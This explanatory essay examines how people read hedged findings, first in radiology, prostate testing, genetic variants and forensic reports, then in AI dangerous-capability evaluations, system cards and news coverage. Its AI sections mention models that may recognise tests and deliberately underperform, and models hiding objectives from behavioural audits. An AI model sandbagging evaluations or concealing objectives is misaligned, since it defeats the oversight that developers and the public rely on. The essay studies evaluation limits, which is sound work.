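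"Probably" does not fit that pattern, since patients rated it above even a statement that the findings "represent" metastatic disease. They may have found an everyday word easier to interpret than jargon, although a high score would also fit the politeness account, in which readers suspect a doctor of softening bad news. A phrase's effect can also depend heavily on the setting. Patients gave "consistent with" one of their lower scores, but mock jurors in the experiment by Garrett and colleagues convicted as often after that phrase as after a firm identification.

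The survey does not show whether patients overestimated their risk, because the researchers compared patients' answers with radiologists' answers, not with how many people turned out to have cancer after such a report. The radiologists could be wrong about their own phrase. At least half of them put "cannot be excluded" at 26 per cent or more, but a radiologist who writes it to protect herself could be using it for patients whose real chance is 3 per cent. The lowest answer option also covered both a patient who thought the chance was 1 per cent, which is close to an all-clear, and one who thought it was 24 per cent. Radiology Business, citing the published article, adds that a larger share of patients than of radiologists responded, with unclear effects on the results.

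Many patients hear about a scan from their family doctor, who has to interpret the radiologist's report first. In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues (2016) asked both groups of doctors what likelihood they attached to phrases used in reports. A high proportion of each group chose the lowest likelihood for "cannot exclude metastatic disease". The abstract gives this as 0 per cent, but the lowest available answer was 0 to 25 per cent. A family doctor who takes the phrase to mean almost no chance may tell the patient that the scan was fine, even though the radiologist didn't say so.

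### Biopsies after an inconclusive prostate test

Sah, Elias and Ariely (2013), in *Investigation momentum*, studied what people do after a hedged result. They used the PSA test, which measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. A high level can mean prostate cancer, but an enlarged prostate can also raise the level, and some men with cancer have a low level. The follow-up test is a biopsy, in which a doctor takes samples of the prostate with several needles.

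The researchers randomly assigned 727 men aged 40 to 75 to four imaginary situations. Men in one group read about the risks and benefits of a biopsy and said whether they would have one. Men in the other three groups also read about PSA tests and imagined receiving a normal, inconclusive or elevated result. According to Nature World News, the researchers defined an inconclusive result as one that provided "no information about whether or not" the man had cancer. The percentages come from I.M. Matters' *Emphasize potential prostate biopsy and cancer treatment outcomes when discussing risks, benefits* (2013), an article in a newsletter of the American College of Physicians.

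| Imagined situation | Would have a biopsy |
|---|---|
| Normal result | 13% |
| No PSA test | 25% |
| Inconclusive result | 40% |
| Elevated result | 62% |

The inconclusive result had a likelihood ratio of 1 by definition, so it gave a man no more reason to have a biopsy than he had before the test. If the men had read it neutrally, about 25 per cent of them would have chosen a biopsy. About 40 per cent did, which is two fifths of the way from the neutral figure to the figure for an elevated result. All the differences between groups were statistically significant. The men acted as though the inconclusive result were mildly bad, so the experiment counts as evidence of an alarm reading.

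It is less clear that they believed they had cancer, because they rated how certain they were of their decision, not how likely they thought cancer was. In Health Imaging's *What can radiology do to curb investigation momentum?*, Sah attributes the effect mainly to people's dislike of unknown odds and their growing commitment to settling a question once they have started on it. A man could want a biopsy for these reasons without thinking cancer any more likely than before. The men without a test didn't know whether they had cancer either, but no test result had just drawn their attention to that uncertainty.

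The study's design allows other explanations. Only the men who imagined a test had read about PSA tests, and this reading may have made prostate cancer seem a more pressing danger. They may also have assumed that a doctor had some reason to test them. A fairer comparison group would have read about PSA tests and then imagined not having one.

People may also do less than they predict in a hypothetical situation. I.M. Matters describes a study of American veterans aged 65 or over, 25,208 of whom had a PSA level above the usual cut-off. Of these, 33 per cent had a biopsy within five years, compared with the 62 per cent in the experiment who said they would. The veterans were older on average and had doctors advising them, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the experiment overestimates biopsy rates.

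Of the 8,313 veterans who had a biopsy, 5.6 per cent had complications within a week. Doctors found cancer in 62.8 per cent and treated most of the men with cancer, including more than three quarters of those aged 85 or over. About one in seven of the treated men became incontinent, and about as many developed erectile dysfunction. These men had elevated results, so some had good reason to accept the risks. A man who has a biopsy only because his test was inconclusive runs the risks of the biopsy, and possibly of treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed him.

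### Genetic variants of uncertain significance

Genetic laboratories have a formal category for hedged results. A woman with breast cancer may be tested for inherited variants that raise cancer risk, for instance in the genes BRCA1 or BRCA2. The laboratory may find a variant known to be harmful, no variant of concern, or a variant whose effect is not yet known, which geneticists call a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). American guidelines tell doctors not to base treatment on a VUS.

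A rough calculation supports that advice. The review *Psychological and health behaviour outcomes following multi-gene panel testing* reports that 7 to 12 per cent of people who take these tests have a harmful variant. In *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026) cite a large study of variants that laboratories later reclassified, in which 11.3 per cent were found to be harmful or probably harmful and the rest benign or probably benign. If those variants are typical, a woman with a VUS is about as likely to carry a harmful variant as she was before the test, so a neutral reading is about right. The hedge also depends on which laboratory does the test. In another study that Nunez and colleagues cite, laboratories disagreed about how to classify 53 per cent of uncertain variants.

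In interviews, many patients have taken a hedged result as a sign of danger. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients*, a review, describes a study of 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). They could recall that the result was uninformative, yet 77 per cent (about 13 people) interpreted it as harmful, and half of those (six or seven) had surgery within a year to reduce their risk. Because the patients remembered the counselling accurately, repeating the facts to them might not have changed their minds.

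The same review describes a study of 30 people with breast or ovarian cancer in which some patients took a VUS as good news and felt elation or relief. A third study found no difference in perceived risk between patients with a VUS and patients with no variant, but only ten of its participants had a VUS, so it could have missed a large difference. These studies show that both misreadings occur, but they are too small to give a reliable estimate of how often.

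It is sometimes reasonable to feel relieved after a test finds a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). *Couples experiences of receiving uncertain results following prenatal microarray or exome sequencing* reviews studies of expectant parents whose baby had a VUS. In one study, parents were relieved to learn that the baby had inherited the variant from one of them, because that parent was reasonably healthy. The parent's health is evidence that the variant is harmless, although a variant can affect a child more than the parent who passed it on. In another study, parents felt numb and dazed, and had not known that the test could give an uncertain result.

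Worry about an inconclusive result can also be reasonable. Scientist Live reports a study that followed women for four years after BRCA testing. Those with inconclusive results were about as worried and distressed as those with harmful variants, and about half of the inconclusive group still had more than a 30 per cent chance of carrying a cancer-causing mutation. All the groups were less worried than before the test.

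Nunez and colleagues examined the records of 326 women in Florida who had cancer in one breast and could have had a lumpectomy, an operation that removes only the tumour. Of the 91 women with a genetic variant of uncertain significance (VUS), 23 (25 per cent) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 (15 per cent) of the 235 with negative results. A double mastectomy does not help such patients live longer, and it doubles the risk of complications such as infection and chronic pain.

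The gap looks wider in the abstract because it compares different figures. Of the women who had a double mastectomy, 39.7 per cent had a VUS, compared with 24.8 per cent of those who had a lumpectomy. The abstract also describes women with a VUS as more than twice as likely to have both breasts removed, based on an odds ratio of 2.2. Odds ratios exaggerate differences between outcomes this common, and by the simple percentages women with a VUS had the operation 1.7 times as often. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.1 to 4.4, so the true effect could be small.

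The records don't show how doctors explained the result, whether the women understood it, or in some cases whether they knew it before deciding on surgery. Some may have chosen surgery because of cancer in their families. Among the 28 women whose variant of uncertain significance (VUS) was in a gene linked to breast cancer, seven of the 17 with a family history or other grounds for testing had both breasts removed, as did one of the other 11. Family history made no separate difference in the statistical analysis of all the patients, but the records of it were incomplete.

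Nunez and colleagues cite two larger studies by Kurian and colleagues, which found that women with a VUS had this surgery no more often than women with negative results. Nunez and colleagues point out that those studies used older data and often narrower genetic tests, and that their own patients were much more often Hispanic. Even so, the larger studies make it doubtful that a VUS generally leads women to have more surgery. *Psychological and health behaviour outcomes* also reports less preventive surgery after a VUS than after a harmful variant. Among the 889 women followed in *Use of breast surveillance between women with pathogenic variants*, those with a VUS had preventive mastectomies at about a sixth of the rate of those with harmful variants. Most women with a VUS therefore do not act as if they had tested positive, whatever they believe about their result.

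One reason may be that surgeons and counsellors interpret the result before any operation. In *Understanding of BRCA VUS genetic results by breast cancer specialists*, 155 cancer doctors and surgeons interpreted a report of this kind. Some 83.9 per cent correctly answered that it showed a mutation of unknown effect, and nobody mistook it for a harmful variant or a negative result. But counselling does not always prevent surgery. *Prophylactic and Therapeutic Breast Conservation in BRCA1/2 Mutation Carriers* cites a study in which one of three women with a VUS chose a preventive mastectomy although counsellors had told her that the result was uninformative.

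### Normal examinations after suspected child abuse

Doctors also write hedged findings for courts. A doctor who examines a child after an allegation of sexual abuse often finds nothing unusual and reports that the normal examination "neither confirms nor rules out" abuse. Many abusive acts leave no mark, and small injuries can heal before anyone examines the child.

How strongly a normal examination counts against abuse depends on how often doctors find signs of injury in abused children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they find signs in 5 per cent of abused children and 1 per cent of other children. A normal examination then has a likelihood ratio of 95/99, and lowers a 50 per cent chance of abuse only to 49 per cent. Now suppose the allegation is of a violent assault the day before, and that doctors would find signs in 60 per cent of such cases. The ratio is then 40/99, and the chance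 falls to 29 per cent. The doctor might use the same sentence in both cases, although the second result is much stronger evidence for the accused.

A juror who assumes that abuse always leaves a mark will take either report to mean that no abuse occurred. The gunshot-residue experiments by Thompson and colleagues give some reason to expect this kind of error, because mock jurors accounted only crudely for the detection rate even when they knew it. But residue on a suspect's hands is very different from a child's account of abuse, which jurors may find convincing or unconvincing whatever the doctor reports.

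Lawyers can also quote only half of the doctor's sentence. The defence can stress that the examination did not confirm abuse, while the prosecution can stress that it did not rule abuse out. Both statements are accurate, but they draw the jury's attention to different possibilities.

### Psychiatric reports that give no opinion

Courts ask psychiatrists and psychologists whether a defendant is competent to stand trial, meaning able to follow the proceedings and help his lawyer, and whether he was legally responsible at the time of the act. An evaluator may give no opinion because the defendant refused to talk or vital records were missing. She may also have a clear opinion that she isn't allowed to state. In American federal criminal trials, the rules of evidence forbid an expert to say whether the defendant had the mental state that a crime or defence requires, though she can describe his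 illness.

A judge who knows why an evaluator gave no opinion on a defendant's competence can sometimes learn from its absence. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants are not competent. Eight of those 20 are too suspicious to speak to the evaluator, and eight of the 80 competent defendants refuse on their lawyers' advice. If the evaluator gives no opinion only on those 16, half of the defendants without an opinion are not competent, compared with a fifth overall. If she gives no opinion only when records are lost, and this happens equally often to competent and incompetent defendants, the chance that a defendant without an opinion is not competent is still a fifth.

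Courts generally presume that a defendant is competent, so he may still face trial if an evaluator's report gives no opinion on his competence. A judge who treats that outcome as a finding of competence mistakes a rule about the burden of proof for a fact about the defendant. The judge can avoid this mistake by ordering another evaluation.

A jury deciding on responsibility usually has no such option. If jurors treat a psychiatrist's lack of an opinion as Madon's participants treated an inconclusive firearms result, they will judge the defendant as though no psychiatrist had examined him. A gap in the evidence counts against the prosecution in a firearms case, but the same neutral reading would count against the defence in the many American courts that require a defendant who pleads insanity to prove it.

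### Why the errors differ

Some of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from their choice of comparison. In the biopsy experiment, the 40 per cent figure suggests alarm when compared with the 25 per cent of men with no test, but would suggest reassurance when compared with the 62 per cent with an elevated result. Most of the research on VUS results lacks an untested group. A negative result lowers a woman's chance of carrying a harmful variant while a VUS leaves it roughly unchanged, so women with a VUS should be somewhat more worried than women with negative results, and a difference in worry does not by itself show that they misread their results.

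Studies of what patients believe and studies of what they do can also differ without contradicting each other. A man who fears a missed cancer far more than a needless biopsy might want the biopsy whenever he puts the chance of cancer above 20 per cent. If an inconclusive result raises his estimate from 15 to 25 per cent, he will choose the biopsy while still thinking he probably doesn't have cancer. Patients could therefore give "cannot exclude" the lowest score of ten phrases and still ask for another scan.

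Unlike mock jurors, the men in the biopsy experiment could do something about their uncertainty. A juror who hears that a comparison was inconclusive cannot send the cartridge case to another laboratory, so he may set the result aside and decide based on the other evidence. Offering a further test may encourage people to act on a result they would otherwise ignore.

Labels probably matter as well. A normal examination of a child and an inconclusive blood test can be equally uninformative, but "normal" sounds like good news. In the biopsy experiment, a normal result roughly halved the share of men who wanted a biopsy, while an inconclusive one raised it by more than half. A normal PSA result carries some information, so the men were right to find it reassuring. A juror who reacted the same way to a normal result from a child's examination would be reassured by a test that was very unlikely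 to find anything.

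## What "cannot rule out" means in AI model evaluations

AI developers cannot let an amateur try to make a biological weapon to find out whether their model would help. Instead, they test the model on related tasks, such as questions about laboratory work, and judge from the scores whether it could help someone make a weapon. Several have been unable to reach a firm answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

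### From a feared use to a published sentence

A developer first identifies a misuse it fears, such as a person with basic scientific training using a model to make and release a dangerous virus. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

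The developer next chooses tests to stand in for the feared use. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests. Many were benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark. In one of the most common, the model has to solve problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In another, the model is given a published laboratory procedure with a deliberate error, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Some developers also run uplift trials, which compare how well people plan with the model's help and with the internet alone.

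Ho and Berg consider a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they call a high score "highly ambiguous", because a model that outscores virologists on written questions may still be of little use to someone without laboratory skills or equipment. By 2025, models were beating human experts on most of these benchmarks. Unlike a firearms examiner's "inconclusive", "cannot rule out" therefore came from doubt about how much the tests mattered, even though the models had done well on them.

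Finally, the developer needs a rule for cases of doubt. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. In a passage that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic concluded that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4. It therefore applied ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. This was a precautionary designation, which means the developer treats a model as over a threshold because tests could not show that it is under it.

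### Result, judgement and safeguards

A developer usually publishes its findings in a system card, a report on how a model was tested. The card covers what the tests measured, whether the developer thinks the model has crossed a threshold, and which safeguards it will apply. Readers can easily confuse the three. Anthropic described its safeguards for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional", and a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that the company treats as if it had.

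Anthropic chose safeguards for Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3, but said it had not determined that the model's capabilities had reached that level. It said it also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them, a reason that had little to do with the model's scores. A reader who takes the safeguards as proof of danger makes the same mistake as a patient who assumes that a hospital has called her back because her scan showed cancer.

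The judgement can also rest on evidence other than tests of the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of automating research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so those tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Their opinions may well have been better evidence than another test with the same problem, but a reader who saw only "very low risk" would probably assume it was based on a measurement.

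Anthropic later changed one of its judgements without finding anything new about what its models could do. It had assessed the risk from its models as very low in February 2026, but raised that to low after discovering that it had left its bioweapon filters off on platforms where contractors chat with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company still thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

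In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, and gave the Mythos version looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The results of a test of the model's knowledge would apply to both versions, but a measurement of how often one version refuses dangerous requests would not apply to the other.

### The same doubt under two rules

In an example with invented numbers, two companies test the same model and agree on the probability that it is over a threshold. The first company applies stronger safeguards unless that probability is below 1 per cent, its standard for ruling out danger. The second applies them only if the probability is above 90 per cent, its standard for showing danger.

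| Chance that the model is over the threshold | Company that must rule danger out | Company that must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | "Danger ruled out", ordinary safeguards | "Threshold not reached", ordinary safeguards |
| 30% | "Cannot rule out danger", stronger safeguards | "Threshold not reached", ordinary safeguards |
| 95% | "Threshold reached", stronger safeguards | "Threshold reached", stronger safeguards |

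At 30 per cent, both companies think the model is probably under the threshold, and neither has claimed it is dangerous. A reader who compares their statements may still conclude that the first company's model is more dangerous, when the only difference is that the second company has protected its model less. "Threshold not reached" is also hard to interpret without knowing the second company's rule, because the company would write it whether its estimate was 0.5 per cent or 30 per cent.

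A company can have good reason to act against a danger it thinks is unlikely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the rule for when to act by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. A 30 per cent chance of danger means odds of about 43 to 100, so the developer should hold the model back even though it is probably safe. The same reasoning applies to adding safeguards, although the harms would differ.

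### The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks

Both companies have published frameworks for making these decisions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "high" and "critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have robust safeguards before it deploys a model that crosses a high threshold. If a model crosses a critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

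OpenAI staff compile the test results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold takes into account all the available evidence and how robust the tests were. According to Samadi, OpenAI requires safeguards once a model has crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy also required them when the company was unsure. How much the two rules differ in practice depends on how much evidence OpenAI wants before it declares a crossing. If a serious possibility is enough, they are much the same.

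Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Samadi, Anthropic concedes in the new version that it cannot say in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead requires the company to make a strong argument for safety and to publish Risk Reports that set out the feared uses, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the system cards of new models, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and complains that the change broke promises people had relied on. Outsiders have less to check Anthropic's safety argument against than they would with a pass mark fixed in advance.

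A system card can report that a model is over one threshold and under another for the same kind of weapon. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, covers biological tests for both ASL-3 and the stricter ASL-4. Anthropic decided that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate, in effect treating the model as over the lower threshold but not the higher one. The two judgments are consistent because, for instance, helping an amateur copy a known weapon is easier than helping an expert design a new one.

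Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the company's second biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Of the 16 people who worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have completed it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model in the same exercise. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Anthropic had to weigh the time saved, which suggests danger, against the low feasibility scores.

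### What 300 trials without a failure show

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of its propensity to cause harm, such as how often it gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request. Many propensity tests end in a null result, meaning the model gave no harmful answer to any of the few hundred prompts.

When a test finds no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the true failure rate. If a model fails at a true rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound because a model that failed more often would pass all 300 trials less than 5 per cent of the time. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by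 the number of trials. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set, Kaur puts the bound at 0.57 per cent, or one harmful answer in 174.

An upper bound of 1 per cent is consistent with any failure rate from zero to 1 per cent. Even a rate far below 1 per cent can cause a great deal of harm. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass a test of 300 prompts about 97 per cent of the time, but would give about 100 harmful answers in a million such requests.

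The bound also applies only to the kind of trial that the testers ran. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, so 300 clean answers to single questions would be weak evidence of how the model handles the whole conversation. When Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries, the prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write. Nobody can check this without a large public collection of real attacks.

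Trials are often not independent either. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded in ten ways. If the model responds to all ten wordings alike, the testers have run only 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. If the correlation between wordings is a mild 0.1, the standard correction treats the 300 prompts as about 158 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 2 per cent.

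Readers also need to know what counted as a trial. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but Kaur points out that the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The four prompts could have produced from four to 20 harmful responses. A user receives one response at a time, so the rate that matters to users could be between about 0.2 and 1.2 per cent.

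A failure count does not show how severe each failure was. One failure in 300 could be a rude joke or usable instructions for a nerve agent. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks it reviewed score safety as pass or fail and ignore severity.

The likelihood ratio shows how quickly a null result becomes less informative as the feared failure becomes rarer. Kaur compares a feared failure rate with an acceptable rate half as high. The table shows how much 520 independent prompts with no failures should change the beliefs of someone who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely.

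| Feared failure rate | Likelihood ratio of no failures | Chance of the feared rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1/14 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% |

The same clean result is strong evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and argues that developers should say which failure rates their tests provide evidence about. In the first row, even one failure in 520 would be evidence that the model's failure rate is lower than feared, because a model with the feared rate would fail about five times.

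Running more prompts helps only up to a point. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and the feared failure rate is below about 14 in a million, even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds of that rate. Kaur does not claim that weapons-related failures are this rare, since nobody has measured them well, but recommends that developers use other kinds of evidence wherever failures might be.

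### Abilities that tests can miss

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a model that refuses 300 requests may still have the knowledge to answer them. Developers therefore also test versions of the model without its trained refusals and give it tools an attacker might use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes these methods as ways to correct a tendency to underestimate risk, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. According to Samadi, OpenAI's framework also treats the ability a model shows in any one test as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw it out.

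The reassurance from a failed attempt to draw out an ability depends on the detection probability, as it did with gunshot residue. Suppose a team of experts succeeds in getting dangerous help from 90 per cent of models over the threshold and 10 per cent of models under it. (A model under the threshold might still give some help that the team counts as a success.) If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 10/90, and an even chance that the model is over the threshold drops to 10 per cent. If the team instead succeeds with 85 per cent of models under the threshold, a failure gives a ratio of 10/15, and the chance drops only to 40 per cent.

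Developers can estimate how often a method finds an ability that is present by trying it on a model known to have that ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method succeeds. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether the experts failed because the model lacked the ability or because their method was poor.

A model might also hide an ability on purpose. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its Risk Report that models may recognise tests and underperform on them. A method that works on a cooperative model would then work less often on one that is hiding an ability, and its failure would be less reassuring.

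Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while outside testers can usually study only its behaviour. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to support such a claim and the access testers have. A model that perfectly hides an objective behaves in tests exactly like a model that has none, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many tests the developer runs.

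This argument is strongest for perfect concealment. If a hidden objective were visible in one test in 100, a long series of tests with no sign of it would be real evidence against it. Seth and Sankarapu also limit their claim to the most serious hidden properties, and accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to measure bias. They call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion, and note that a fragile claim may still be true.

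Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. They cite a study in which simple classifiers, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of its deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. At those rates, the absence of a flag would be strong evidence that a response is honest, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/20 or lower. But outside testers seldom get the access to the model's internals that the method requires, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such techniques are mature enough to close the gap alone.

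### Which result would have changed the conclusion?

Critics complain that system cards report scores and conclusions without explaining how the scores led to the conclusions. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". In his review of Claude Opus 4.6, he noted that Anthropic did not explain why it was confident that a surprisingly low score on a sabotage test was real.

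Even when a developer states a threshold, readers sometimes cannot interpret it. In the Opus 4 card, the threshold for one uplift trial was five times the baseline, and people with only the internet had scored 25 per cent. Ho and Berg ask whether someone using the model would therefore have had to score 125 per cent. That could be possible if scores can exceed 100, but the card did not give the range. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one harmful-response rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials.

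The missing explanation affects how much a reader can learn from the conclusion. If a developer would have written "threshold not reached" after any plausible set of scores, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the sentence a radiologist includes in every report. If a modestly higher score would have led the developer to write "cannot rule out", "threshold not reached" is informative even to someone who never sees the score.

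Anthropic has given two main replies. First, it admits in its policy that it cannot specify the decisive tests in advance. This is reasonable for new kinds of danger, but it does not explain why a developer could not say afterwards which results would have changed its mind. Second, Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, and METR will publish the results of its assessments.

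Ho and Berg accept that secrecy justifies some omissions, but not all, since knowing the range of a score would hardly help anyone build a weapon. They also point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find. Outside evaluators can reduce that problem if they are independent enough, and Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company they assess. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which proposes a method for limiting safety claims to what the tests support, warns that an audit can become "compliance theatre" if the developer alone defines its terms.

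OpenAI's framework suggests a different answer to the critics, because a decision based on all the evidence doesn't have to depend on a single score. A developer could still describe a combination of results that would have reversed its conclusion. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have said whether a feasibility score of 6 out of 10, with the same time savings, would have put the model over CB-2.

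## What happens to hedged AI findings on the way to the public

When a developer writes in a system card that it "cannot rule out" a danger, most people who hear about it probably do so through a news story or a newsletter. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, for example, is more than 120 pages long. Each writer who passes a finding on has to shorten it, and may drop the hedge. The four findings below, from 2025 and 2026, are hand-picked, so they show how hedges change but not how often.

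### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, so it released the model under its ASL-3 safeguards. The quoted statement summarized mixed test results.

| Test | Low enough to reassure | High enough to alarm | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's bioweapon plans, compared with plans made using only the internet | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
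| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | No separate limit | More than 80% | 52% |

A journalist could have written a reassuring story from the weapons questions alone or a frightening one from the first virology task alone. The planning trial was itself ambiguous, because its result fell within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable but the company thought it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the average scores were 63 per cent with the model and 25 per cent without it, each give or take 13 points. Within those margins, the model could have raised scores by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. All the participants made critical errors, with or without the model. Most of Anthropic's tests were meant to show that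 a model falls below a threshold, and these mixed results did not show that, so "cannot clearly rule out" is a fair description.

Anthropic kept the hedge in its announcement. It said its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard of protection without being sure that Opus 4 needed it, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

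Perrigo's TIME magazine article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, began by reporting that the newest AI models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons". This shifted the emphasis from what Anthropic said it had been unable to establish to what the models could do. Both Anthropic's sentence and TIME's leave the question open, but readers of TIME's sentence don't learn that the doubt came from tests with mixed results.

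Perrigo attributed the alarming version to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told him that somebody could try to synthesize something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Further down, the article quotes Kaplan as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Later writers could therefore quote Kaplan on either the danger or the doubt.

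Anthropic had said that it did not yet know whether Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. The Center for AI Safety (2025), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, left this uncertainty out of its newsletter. It described Opus 4 as Anthropic's "first model to meet its ASL-3 safety measure", and explained that this measure designates models that pose substantial risk. The people who dropped the hedge were specialists, so a lack of technical knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

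Anthropic's label may have contributed to the mistake. In 2023 the company described ASL-3 as the "next level of risk", which made it a property of the model. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson said an October 2024 revision had changed the levels to refer to safety measures. A writer still using the old definition would take "released under ASL-3" to mean that the model had failed a test.

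Debbie Coffey, who writes a newsletter about AI risks, then read the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Her headline, *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*, stated the danger as fact, and she called it a prediction that "has quickly become a reality". The Center's newsletter did not include Kaplan's disclaimer, so she would have had to go back to TIME or the system card to find it.

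Her headline has some basis in the evidence, because people in the planning trial wrote much better plans with the model. But a better plan does not by itself give someone a weapon, and all the plans had critical errors. Anthropic itself later placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

Other outlets kept the hedge in very little space. NBC DFW, a Texas television station, told readers in its opening bullet points that the company was taking precautions and had not determined whether the model had crossed the benchmark. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that it remained unclear whether the model strictly required ASL-3. A short report can be accurate, so lack of space doesn't explain why others left the doubt out.

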